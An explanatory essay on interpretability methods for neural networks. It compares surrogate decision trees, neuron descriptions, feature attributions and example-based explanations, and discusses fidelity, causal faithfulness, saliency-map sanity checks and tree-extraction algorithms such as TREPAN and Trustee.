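# Four ways to explain a neural network: decision trees, neuron descriptions, feature attributions and examples compared

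## What is there to explain in a neural network, and what kinds of explanation are there?

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a very large number of simple calculations. Its developers choose a layout, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside that layout, example by example, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The developers don't write the rules the network follows, and they can print every one of the adjusted numbers and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Research on this problem is called interpretability or explainable AI, and its explanations take quite different forms: a flowchart, a sentence about one component, a set of scores over the words of a prompt, or a list of training documents. Comparing them first requires some idea of what a network contains.

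### Neurons, layers and ReLU

The smallest working part is the neuron, which textbooks also call a unit. The name is mostly history. As Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, it goes back to a simplified model of the brain cell from 1943, and modern networks for language no longer draw on the biology. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more constant, the bias:

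z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

It then passes z through a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line, and the result is the neuron's activation. The simplest such function, and perhaps the most common, is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero, so relu(z) = max(z, 0). Suppose the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the bias is 0.5, and the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The sum is 0.87, which ReLU leaves unchanged. With a bias of −0.5, the sum would be −0.13 and the neuron would output 0.

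Neurons are arranged in layers. In the standard arrangement, every neuron receives the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The bend in ReLU makes stacking layers worthwhile, because several layers of plain weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The function XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 ("off") or 1 ("on"), and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is on. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron, an early kind of neuron that outputs 1 if its weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise, cannot compute XOR. The four possible inputs form the corners of a square, which a perceptron divides with one straight line. The two corners that need the answer 1 are diagonally opposite, so no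 single line can separate them from the other two.

One hidden layer removes the difficulty. The following network, which Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, has two hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2·relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Call the hidden neurons h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The four cases come out like this:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output h₁ − 2h₂ |
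|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron h₁ counts the inputs that are on. The neuron h₂ stays at zero until the count passes one, and when both inputs are on, its weight of −2 cancels the count. (The textbook version also applies ReLU to the output, which changes nothing in these four cases.) The inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0 produce the same pair of hidden activations, so it is impossible to work out from those activations which input was on. The formula also accepts values between 0 and 1. With both inputs at 0.5 the output is 1, although neither input is fully on, so an explanation can match the network in all four on/off cases and still be wrong for values in between.

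The whole network has nine parameters, meaning its weights and biases. The textbook sets them by hand, but real networks get theirs through training.

### From the small network to a language model

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. In a draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that continues the string "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44 and "the" at 0.33. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but a twelve-word German title in the same chapter breaks into 27 tokens. To write text, a program picks a token from the model's probability distribution, appends it to the string and runs the model again. Models answer questions in the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", a good model gives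 "Charles" a high probability.

Training begins with the same task. The developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, and after each wrong guess the training procedure shifts the weights to make the right token more likely. They then train the model further on instructions with example responses, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on problems whose solutions a program can check. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters rather than nine, and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

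The model, a transformer, turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and revises that vector step by step through a stack of blocks with the same structure. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, write that the stack usually has 12 to 96 blocks or more. They describe the vector at each token's position as a "residual stream", which every component takes its input from and adds its output back into. Two components in each block do most of the computation.

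Attention carries information from one position in the text to another. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector for "it" has to include information from "chicken". If the last word were "wide", it would have to include information from "road". In simplified form, attention computes a weighted sum of the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, weighting each vector by how well it matches the current one.

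Attention is followed by a feedforward layer, also called an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which handles each position separately. Its formula is relu(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Like the XOR network, but on a larger scale, it computes weighted sums, applies ReLU, then computes weighted sums again. The original transformer of 2017 had vectors of 512 numbers and 2,048 hidden units in each MLP layer. Many later models use a smoother function in place of ReLU. Researchers normally use "neuron" in a language model to mean one of these hidden units.

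The table above explains the XOR network completely, and anyone can hold it in mind. The same record of sums and products for a language model would be just as complete, but too long to be useful to a reader. Any usable explanation of a language model therefore leaves out most of the network, and the kinds of explanation differ first of all in what they keep.

### Four families of explanation

A surrogate explains the network's whole input-output function. It is a simpler model built to give the same outputs as the network, so that people can study it instead. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, which applies a sequence of tests to the input until it reaches a leaf that holds the result.

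A neuron description explains one internal part of a network. It is a short text stating what makes a neuron activate, such as "activates on the names of rivers", or what the neuron adds to the output.

A feature attribution explains one output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The course slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025) use the example of a film review, "The year's best and most unpredictable comedy", which a model labelled positive. The attribution highlights the tokens that mattered for the label.

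Example-based explanations use other cases to explain a single output. Some use training examples and look at each one's influence, which is how the output would change if the developers removed or reweighted that example and retrained the network. Others use comparison cases, such as a counterfactual example, which is a slightly changed input that gets a different answer from the network.

On the XOR network the four look like this:

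| Family | An instance on the XOR network | Usual scope |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | A tree that tests x₁, then x₂, and has the right answer in each of its four leaves | Global |
| Neuron description | "h₂ activates only when both inputs are on" | Global, but for one part |
| Feature attribution | For the input 1, 0: a score of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ | Local |
| Example-based explanation | Changing 1, 0 to 1, 1 turns the output from 1 to 0 | Mostly local |

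A local explanation concerns one output, and a global one concerns the network's behaviour over all inputs. These terms fit surrogates and attributions well enough, although some small surrogates are only meant to hold near a single input. They fit neuron descriptions less well. The description of h₂ covers every on-off input but does not determine the network's output, which also depends on h₁. It therefore helps to ask whether a "global" explanation covers the whole network or only part of it.

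The table has no training example because somebody chose this network's weights instead of training it. The influence half of the family needs training data, so it applies only to trained networks.

All four families explain a network that already exists, which philosophers and computer scientists call "post hoc" explanation. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* describes post hoc methods as building a second, "explanation" model to account for the black box. That description fits surrogates very well but fits a list of training documents poorly, because such a list is not a model. The alternative is to build a system that is transparent by design, for instance by using a decision tree as the working model from the start. A decision tree can therefore play either role, but it can disagree with the network only when it is a surrogate for one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*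 (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) counts transparency by design as one of three threads in the field, alongside local attribution and the study of internal mechanisms. How accurate a post hoc explanation is (its fidelity) and how many what-if questions it answers (its explanatory power) are separate from which family it belongs to.

### In what sense these are levels

People who rank the families by depth, with surrogates on the surface and neurons at the bottom, usually borrow a scheme from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision. *Vision* (Marr, 1982), published after his death, separates three levels at which one can explain a machine that processes information. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure and the representations it works on, and the implementation level concerns the physical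 parts. One illustration in the book shows three things that have the same function but almost nothing else in common: a formula for filtering an image, a patch of retina that roughly carries out the formula, and a silicon chip built for the same purpose.

Marr asks whether the levels are really independent and answers "Not really", because the task alone determines what has to be computed, but the choice of algorithm depends on both the task and the hardware. The earlier *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) listed four "nearly independent" levels instead of three, with the extra one for the step at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms.

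*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the three levels to language models. Its computational-level analysis starts from the training objective, which developers know exactly. A system trained to predict the next token should do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability shouldn't matter. Earlier experiments by Thomas McCoy and colleagues on GPT-4, a model from 2023, support this prediction. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary writing. When it decoded a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% if the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words.

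For the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues draw on methods from psychology that infer representations from behaviour. For example, researchers asked language models to rate how similar pairs of colours are and reconstructed the colour wheel from the ratings. Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level, together with experiments that replace activations to see what changes.

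Surrogates belong at the computational level. The tree in the table above computes the same function as the XOR network on the four inputs, but by a different procedure. The tree tests x₁ and then x₂, while the network adds the two together and never tests either alone. Even a perfect match in outputs is therefore no evidence that a surrogate works the way the network does. The tree can still be useful. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) similarly argues that an account of human thought in terms of symbols and rules can be useful at the computational level even if it is wrong at the algorithmic one.

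Neuron descriptions are harder to assign to a level. Ku and colleagues would put them at the implementation level, though they concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper about consciousness in AI, gives Python code running on a MacBook and a person sorting index cards by hand as examples of implementation. By that standard, a network's weights are part of the algorithm, since the same weights can run on different chips. Both readings are plausible for the XOR network, where the neuron h₂ is a component that one can switch off and also a step in a procedure ("find how far the count exceeds one"). A description that states only when h₂ activates identifies the component but leaves out the step.

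The scheme breaks down for attributions. For the input 1, 0, measured against a baseline (a reference input) of 0, 0, the scores are 1 and 0, because setting x₁ back to 0 lowers the output by 1 and x₂ is already 0. A network that copied x₁ to its output would get the same scores on this input, and so would one that computed "at least one input is on". The attribution describes only one output relative to one baseline, so it doesn't determine the function or the procedure, and it doesn't describe any internal part. A counterfactual example is similarly limited, because it gives only two points of the input-output function, a small piece of a computational-level account, and no procedure.

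Training examples fall outside Marr's levels for a different reason. The levels describe how a machine works now, while influence concerns how it came to work that way. Suppose somebody trained a network on XOR and happened to arrive at the same nine numbers as the textbook network. The two networks would be identical at all three levels, but only one would have a training history. Ku and colleagues do include training in the computational level, but they use the objective and the general character of the text, and neither identifies the particular document behind a particular answer.

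## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the network, and how much it explains?

The decision tree for XOR matches the network on the four on/off inputs but works differently inside. Before calling such a tree true of the network, one has to say which facts about the network it should get right. These are usually the network's outputs.

### Agreement with the outputs

Fidelity is the probability that the explanation and the network agree on an input drawn from a stated distribution. Write f(x) for the network's output on an input x, and g(x) for the output that the explanation predicts:

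fidelity = P(g(x) = f(x)), with x drawn from the distribution D

People estimate how closely an explanation matches the network by running both on a sample of inputs and counting how often their outputs agree. Outputs on a continuous scale almost never match exactly, so people measure the size of the error instead.

The result depends heavily on D. For example, a tree could test whether each input of the XOR network is above 0.5. If we round the network's output to 0 or 1, the tree's fidelity is 100% on the four on/off inputs, but 75% when both inputs vary evenly between 0 and 1. When both inputs are 0.4, for instance, the tree outputs 0 while the network outputs 0.8, which rounds to 1.

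A worse problem arises when the network gives one answer much more often than the other. If a network that checks messages for fraud answers "no" 95% of the time, the explanation "it always answers no" has a fidelity of 95%, although it doesn't show what makes the network answer "yes". The rule "yes if the message asks for a password" could tell us more about that and still score lower. If the network flags 50 of 1,000 messages, and the rule flags 40 of those plus 50 others, the rule matches the network on 940 messages, a fidelity of 94%. On a sample with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers from the network, the rule would score about 87% and "always no" would score 50%.

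A fidelity figure therefore means little without knowing how well the best constant answer would do. R², a common measure for numerical outputs, includes this comparison. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an explanation that does no better than always predicting the average.

### Agreement with the network is not accuracy on the task

An explanation can match a network closely and still be a poor guide to whatever the network predicts. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured the difference with a "linearity score". For a network f, one finds the linear model g (a plain weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) whose outputs come closest to the network's, and computes the R² of g against f:

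λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

The formula does not use the actual data, so a high score means only that a linear model can imitate this network. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy data from the curve y = x·sin(x). The network fitted the data with an R² of 0.98, but its linearity score was −0.01, as expected, because no straight line follows that curve.

The more interesting case uses a public dataset of medical insurance costs. The network's linearity score there was 0.92, so the surrogate reproduced most of its behaviour. Against the actual costs, the three models did as follows:

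| Model | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Neural network trained on the costs | 0.87 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs | 0.67 |

The network's advantage over the simple linear model lay in the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate, also linear, missed. It is unsurprising that the surrogate did worse than the simple model, which is by construction the best linear fit to its training data. The size of the gap is more surprising, given a score of 0.92.

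Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and tested it on the tails. The linearity score, which measures the surrogate's fidelity to the network, was about 0.65 both in the middle and in the richest tenth. Yet the surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network did in the middle and better than the network did in the richest tenth.

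A surrogate can still be a good description of a network despite these results. Somebody auditing an insurer's model, for example, wants a surrogate that copies the model's mistakes. But the results are a reason not to read a surrogate as an account of what drives insurance costs, even when its fidelity is high. The results come from small networks and linear surrogates, so the size of the gap may well differ for trees or larger models.

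### What happens when somebody changes the network

Fidelity compares outputs while the network runs normally. Causal faithfulness is stricter because it requires the explanation to predict correctly what happens when somebody changes the network or its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example even smaller than XOR. The input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

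Three explanations of this network have a fidelity of 100%: the output comes from A, it comes from B, or either unit is enough. If A is set to 1 by hand while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only A. Choosing the shortest explanation that fits the outputs would not have found the correct one, because both of the shorter explanations are incomplete and there is no reason to prefer either.

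The example also shows how ablation, the usual way of testing a component, can mislead. Switching off A alone changes nothing, because B still carries the input, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that A plays no role. Méloux and colleagues cite 2023 work on language models in which ablating seemingly important components failed to change the behaviour, for the same reason.

Completeness, meaning how much of the network an explanation covers, is a separate matter. The description of h₂ is correct but leaves out h₁. A full list of weights covers the whole network and can be used to predict the effect of any change.

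### How much an explanation explains

According to the philosopher of science James Woodward (1997), an explanation shows how the outcome would change if the conditions behind it changed, so one can use it to answer "what if things had been different" questions. An explanation that answers more of these questions correctly explains more.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, turned this into an account of explanatory depth. Their running example is a formula that gives a plant's height as a weighted sum of the water and fertiliser it receives. The formula explains something because it predicts the effect of a little more water. A theory of plant physiology would be a deeper explanation because it would still hold where the formula fails, for instance if the plant received a season's water in one day.

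They also hold that a generalisation explains nothing unless it correctly predicts at least one change that would make the outcome different. "It always answers no" has 95% fidelity but no explanatory power, because it identifies no change that would turn a "no" into a "yes". The password rule has slightly lower fidelity, but it meets the condition if adding such a request to a harmless message actually changes the network's answer.

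Hitchcock and Woodward require an explanation to hold for all values in some neighbourhood of the actual ones, so being right at scattered points is not enough. As an example, they construct a distorted law of falling bodies that gives correct results for a few chosen heights and wrong ones for all the heights between, and they compare it to a stopped watch. A list of the XOR network's four on/off cases also fails the requirement, but it can be met by describing how the output changes between those cases: it rises from 0 to 1 as the sum of the inputs goes from 0 to 1, and falls back to 0 as the sum goes from 1 to 2.

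Perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation, on their account, is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law of free fall holds only near the Earth's surface. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they also cover a fall on Mars. For a language model, the background condition might be the developer's standing instructions. An explanation that holds under only one set of instructions is shallower than one that also predicts how the model would behave under others.

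A deeper explanation can be less accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward note that in biology and the social sciences, rules of thumb based on local data are often more accurate within their own domain than deeper theories. Similarly, a description fitted to one narrow type of prompt could have higher fidelity on those prompts than a general account of the mechanism.

Brevity is harder to reconcile with power, because each added detail lets an explanation answer more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake's objection that, by Woodward's standard, the most detailed explanation is always the best. For a neural network, that would be the list of weights. Woodward later answered that a coarse quantity sometimes makes the finer details irrelevant, as the temperature and pressure of a gas approximately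 do for its individual molecules.

The XOR network has such a quantity, the sum of its inputs. The output depends only on that sum, so one sentence covers every input between 0 and 1. But that sentence doesn't tell readers what happens if somebody switches off h₂, which changes the output for 1, 1 to 2. Explaining that takes a longer account that mentions the neurons. A language model may not have similarly convenient quantities, and readers can't make up for their absence with patience alone. Méloux and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components, though it takes experiments with people to find out whether a given explanation helps them predict a model.

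### Convincing pictures from networks that have learned nothing

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. It is a poor test of whether the explanation is true of the network, because a person can judge it without running the network. Yet visual appeal often guided the development of saliency maps, which are feature attributions that highlight the pixels in an image that supposedly mattered.

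Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs. At each step, they recomputed the map for the same picture. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change a great deal.

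The plain gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel, gave a quite different map when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the calculation, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no network. Consistent with this, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that in a later rerun on images, random weights changed the maps from all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified.

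With integrated gradients, another popular method, the outline of the bird in the test picture stayed visible through several steps, so the maps looked alike. But the positive and negative scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the signed scores and those of the original map fell to about zero almost at once.

In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in a test picture, and an analyst who saw only that highlighting could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

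### Are the randomisation tests themselves reliable?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can produce these failures. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit's pixels, so similar maps for the two networks could both be correct.

To test this, they built tasks in which the trained and untrained networks should respond to different things. In one task, each image combined two photographs of objects from two fixed groups, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the object from the first group, here the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one. It therefore passed this test after failing the original, and the plain gradient also passed.

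Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further faults in the test. First, a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score, because maps score better the more they change, and two maps of noise are as different as maps can be. Second, randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers pass on no information about a patch of lake, the output can't depend on the lake whatever the upper layers do, so a correct map must leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation beat the plain gradient when they blurred parts of each picture and checked whether the output changed as the map implied it should.

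Hedström, Weber and colleagues, two of whom had worked with Binder, replied in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). They kept the idea of the test but corrected its procedure. One version randomises the network from the bottom layer up and averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image, which cancels much of the noise. Another compares the original network only with a fully random one and measures how much more disordered the map becomes.

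Averaging made the gradient methods look worse, as Binder and colleagues had predicted. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, on an image-similarity score with a maximum of 1. Noise therefore accounts for a small part of the original differences. With the other version, no method was best on every dataset and network.

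The critics accept that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. Their objections undermine using these tests to rank methods or to reject one outright, but do less to defend an individual map. If a trained and an untrained network give the same map for the same picture, that map is no evidence of what the network learned, whether the method or the picture caused the match. Passing the tests proves little, because noise also passes. Yona and Greenfeld themselves suggest that the requirement may be too weak to tell the existing methods apart.

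### Explanations as statistical estimates

Other explanations besides saliency maps have this problem. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions with the standard analysis of the time. Méloux and colleagues collect similar cases from across interpretability.

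Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. They often succeed even on random networks. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features, have also yielded apparently meaningful features from transformers with random weights. In one type of causal method, researchers match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm, then test the match by intervening on those states. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods of this type can, in general, find such matches in random networks. A sufficiently flexible way of matching states to steps can succeed even when the network does not carry out the algorithm. This is the most worrying case, because interventions were supposed to rule out such errors.

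Méloux and colleagues trace these failures to a common cause: the evidence usually fits several incompatible explanations, and the method reports one of them. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first states which questions about the network matter and how much weight each has (a distribution μ), which explanations are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

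L(e) = E[D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)], with the question q drawn from μ

Here D is the measure of error, not the input distribution from the definition of fidelity. If every question has the form "What is the output on this input?" and a wrong answer counts as 1, then L(e) is 1 minus the fidelity. Adding questions about altered components makes L(e) a measure of causal faithfulness. If at least one allowed explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can reduce the number that do but never increase it, as in the example with A and B. In these terms, explanatory power is the range of questions over which the error stays low.

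They also recommend a significance test. One applies the same method to B randomised networks and counts how many score at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, none of which matches the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Méloux and colleagues trained probes on BERT, an older language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews, and compared the results with those from 100 randomised copies of BERT. No layer stood out from the randomised copies, although the probes beat guessing at every layer, which many researchers would have taken as a finding. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers stood out. In a small model called Pythia-160m, they tried to read latitude and longitude from place names. The vectors that the tokens start with gave an R² of about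 0.45 before any transformer block had run, and only the last layers were clearly better than randomised ones. The comparison measures what the trained network adds. Layers that fail it may still contain the information, since much of it is present in the words themselves.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) takes the related position that explanations of finished models are ordinary statistics computed on a complicated function. Méloux and colleagues find this compatible with their view as long as the questions concern normal outputs, but argue that a claim such as "this component carries out this step" needs interventions as well. They concede that their scheme only requires researchers to declare which questions they chose, and can't stop them from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation.

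A comparison with random networks means something different for surrogates such as decision trees. A tree that closely imitates an untrained network correctly describes that network's outputs, so its high fidelity is not a false discovery. But if another tree imitates the trained network equally well, its fidelity alone doesn't show that it has captured something the network learned.

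## How closely can a decision tree or a set of rules imitate a trained network?

A surrogate tree learns from the network's answers instead of the correct ones. Researchers usually run the network on a collection of inputs and record its outputs, mistakes included, as labels. An ordinary tree-growing program then builds a tree that reproduces those labels. Finally, researchers run both models on new inputs and measure how often the two agree, which is the tree's fidelity.

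The tree grows one test at a time. At each leaf, the program tries many tests, such as "is x₁ above 0.5?", and keeps the one that best separates inputs that get different answers from the network. A common score for a leaf, which *ShapShift* (2026) states for surrogate trees, is the number of pairs of inputs in it that get different answers. The four on/off inputs of XOR contain four such pairs. A test on x₁ leaves one pair in each branch, and a test on x₂ in both branches then leaves none, so the tree is finished.

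Choosing a tree's tests one by one is quick but may miss the best tree of a given size. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) suggests reusing the slower methods that search for an optimal tree, with the network's outputs instead of the usual labels. It also distinguishes fidelity from the much stronger requirement that the tree match the model on every possible input.

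The four on/off inputs don't determine the tree's thresholds, since 0.1 fits them as well as 0.5. With thresholds at 0.5, the tree's fidelity over all values between 0 and 1 is 75%, no better than always answering 1. Running the network on points between the corners shows that its output rounds to 0 only near (0, 0) and (1, 1). A tree with four tests that answers 0 when both inputs are below ⅓ or both are above ⅔, and 1 otherwise, has a fidelity of about 92% and is still right in all four on/off cases.

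Someone growing a tree to imitate a network can create more training examples by running the network on new inputs and using its outputs as labels. Someone growing a tree from real data can't do this, because new data with correct labels is expensive or impossible to get.

### TREPAN and the use of extra queries

Craven and Shavlik's 1995 algorithm TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, is built around this advantage. Ordinary tree-growing programs often choose the lowest tests badly because every split leaves fewer examples for the tests below it. TREPAN generates new inputs and uses the network to label them. For a node deep in the tree, it draws a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to all the tests that lead to the node. It used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each split. Because it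 draws each feature separately, some of these inputs may be combinations that never occur in reality.

The second addition was the "m of n" test, which holds when at least m of its n conditions are true, for example "at least 2 of these 3: a, not b, c". An ordinary tree needs several tests to express the same thing. TREPAN starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time, sometimes raising m, as long as the split improves. Such tests suit a network that works by adding up inputs. For XOR, a tree could test "at least 1 of the 2 inputs is on" and then "at least 2 of the 2 are on", which is close to what the neurons h₁ and h₂ compute.

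TREPAN also decides which part of the tree to extend next. It gives every unfinished node n a priority:

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A node that receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them has a priority of 0.04. A node that receives 10% of inputs and agrees on half of them has a priority of 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first. This best-first order matters because the tree has a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests to keep it readable.

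TREPAN was tested on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and identifying the party of US Congress members from their votes. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 neurons. C4.5, the standard tree-growing program of the time, learned from the real labels.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
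|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference on the promoter task could be due to chance. They were also smaller. On the protein-coding task they averaged 10 tests, compared with 155 for the C4.5 trees, though a TREPAN test can list several conditions. Craven and Shavlik used size to measure how understandable a tree is and did not test the trees on readers.

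On the promoter data, the tree's fidelity is lower than its accuracy. Because there are only two possible answers, one of the two models must be right whenever they disagree. The fidelity and the two models' accuracies together imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on almost 6% of the sequences. Those cases are a gain for someone who wants good predictions, but they are still errors in the tree's account of the network.

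### Soft trees

Two decades later the networks were much larger, and researchers tried trees on raw images. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their tree is "soft", meaning that each node assigns a probability to its two branches instead of choosing one outright:

P(go right at node i) = σ(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)

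The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector x holds the brightness of every pixel, and wᵢ holds one weight per pixel, so each node is a neuron. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits. Training starts with a tree of fixed size and adjusts all the weights together, whereas TREPAN adds tests one by one.

With the correct labels alone, a soft tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45% accuracy on new digits. A network with two convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filter all over the image) reached 99.21%. When Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a mixture of the correct labels and the network's predictions, it reached 96.76%, about halfway between those results. The network's predictions are more informative than the labels because they include probabilities, so a 3 that resembles an 8 gets some probability for both.

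The result was much weaker on Letter, a dataset of numerical measurements of printed capital letters, where a tree of depth 9 reached 78.0% accuracy by itself and 81.0% with help from a group of networks that scored 95.9%. The accuracies on both datasets also put limits on fidelity. The tree and the network must have agreed on between 96.0% and 97.6% of the digits, and the tree and the group of networks on between 77% and 85% of the letters.

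The soft tree does better on digits, but a person can't read its splits the way they can read the named conditions in a TREPAN test. Each split is a learned filter, an image of positive and negative weights over all 784 pixels, and a full tree of depth 8 has 255 of them. Some make sense on inspection. In a smaller tree that Frosst and Hinton display, one of the lowest nodes only has to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter responds to the two places where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. But a node near the top has to divide a mixture of many digits, and nothing in the training forces its filter to match a feature that has a name. To explain one answer, a reader has to follow up to eight filters from the root to the most probable leaf. Averaging over all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but then the explanation has to include every filter in the tree.

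### What surrogate trees have exposed

An imperfect copy of a network can still be useful if it reveals that the network relies on something it shouldn't. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool for this called Trustee. It grows a tree on a sample of the network's answers, finds the inputs on which the two disagree, adds them to the training data and grows a new tree, typically 50 times. It then takes the tree with the highest fidelity and prunes it to the few branches that handle the most inputs. Pruning can matter a great deal, since the full tree for one classifier had 899 nodes. Trustee repeats this process about ten times and keeps the pruned tree that agrees best with the others, so that the result depends less on any one sample.

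One of their cases is a published network that reads the first 784 bytes of a recorded internet session and decides whether the traffic went through a VPN, a service that encrypts a user's connection. Its reported precision and recall were at least 99.9%. Trustee produced a tree with three tests, each on a single byte, that matched the network on every test case. Jacobs and colleagues looked up those bytes and found that all the ordinary recordings began with an extra header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same position held different kinds of information in the two groups. The byte in the first test was a code for the type of internet protocol in one group and part of a machine's hardware address in the other, neither of which is related to encryption.

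They then tested the tree causally by altering the three bytes in the VPN recordings to look like those of ordinary traffic. The tree's logic would now put every VPN recording in the wrong class, but the network's F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1, stayed at 0.955. Altering a block of 32 bytes lowered the score to 0.856. Altering the first 128 bytes lowered it to 0.398, and the network did about as well as a coin flip.

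The tree therefore had perfect fidelity on the test data but was wrong about which bytes the network needed. The network could use other shortcuts in the same headers instead, just as the network with units A and B could use B. But the tree led the researchers to the right diagnosis, that the network had learned how the recordings were made. I think this is the most instructive case for surrogates generally, because it shows how a tree can raise suspicions that further experiments can confirm.

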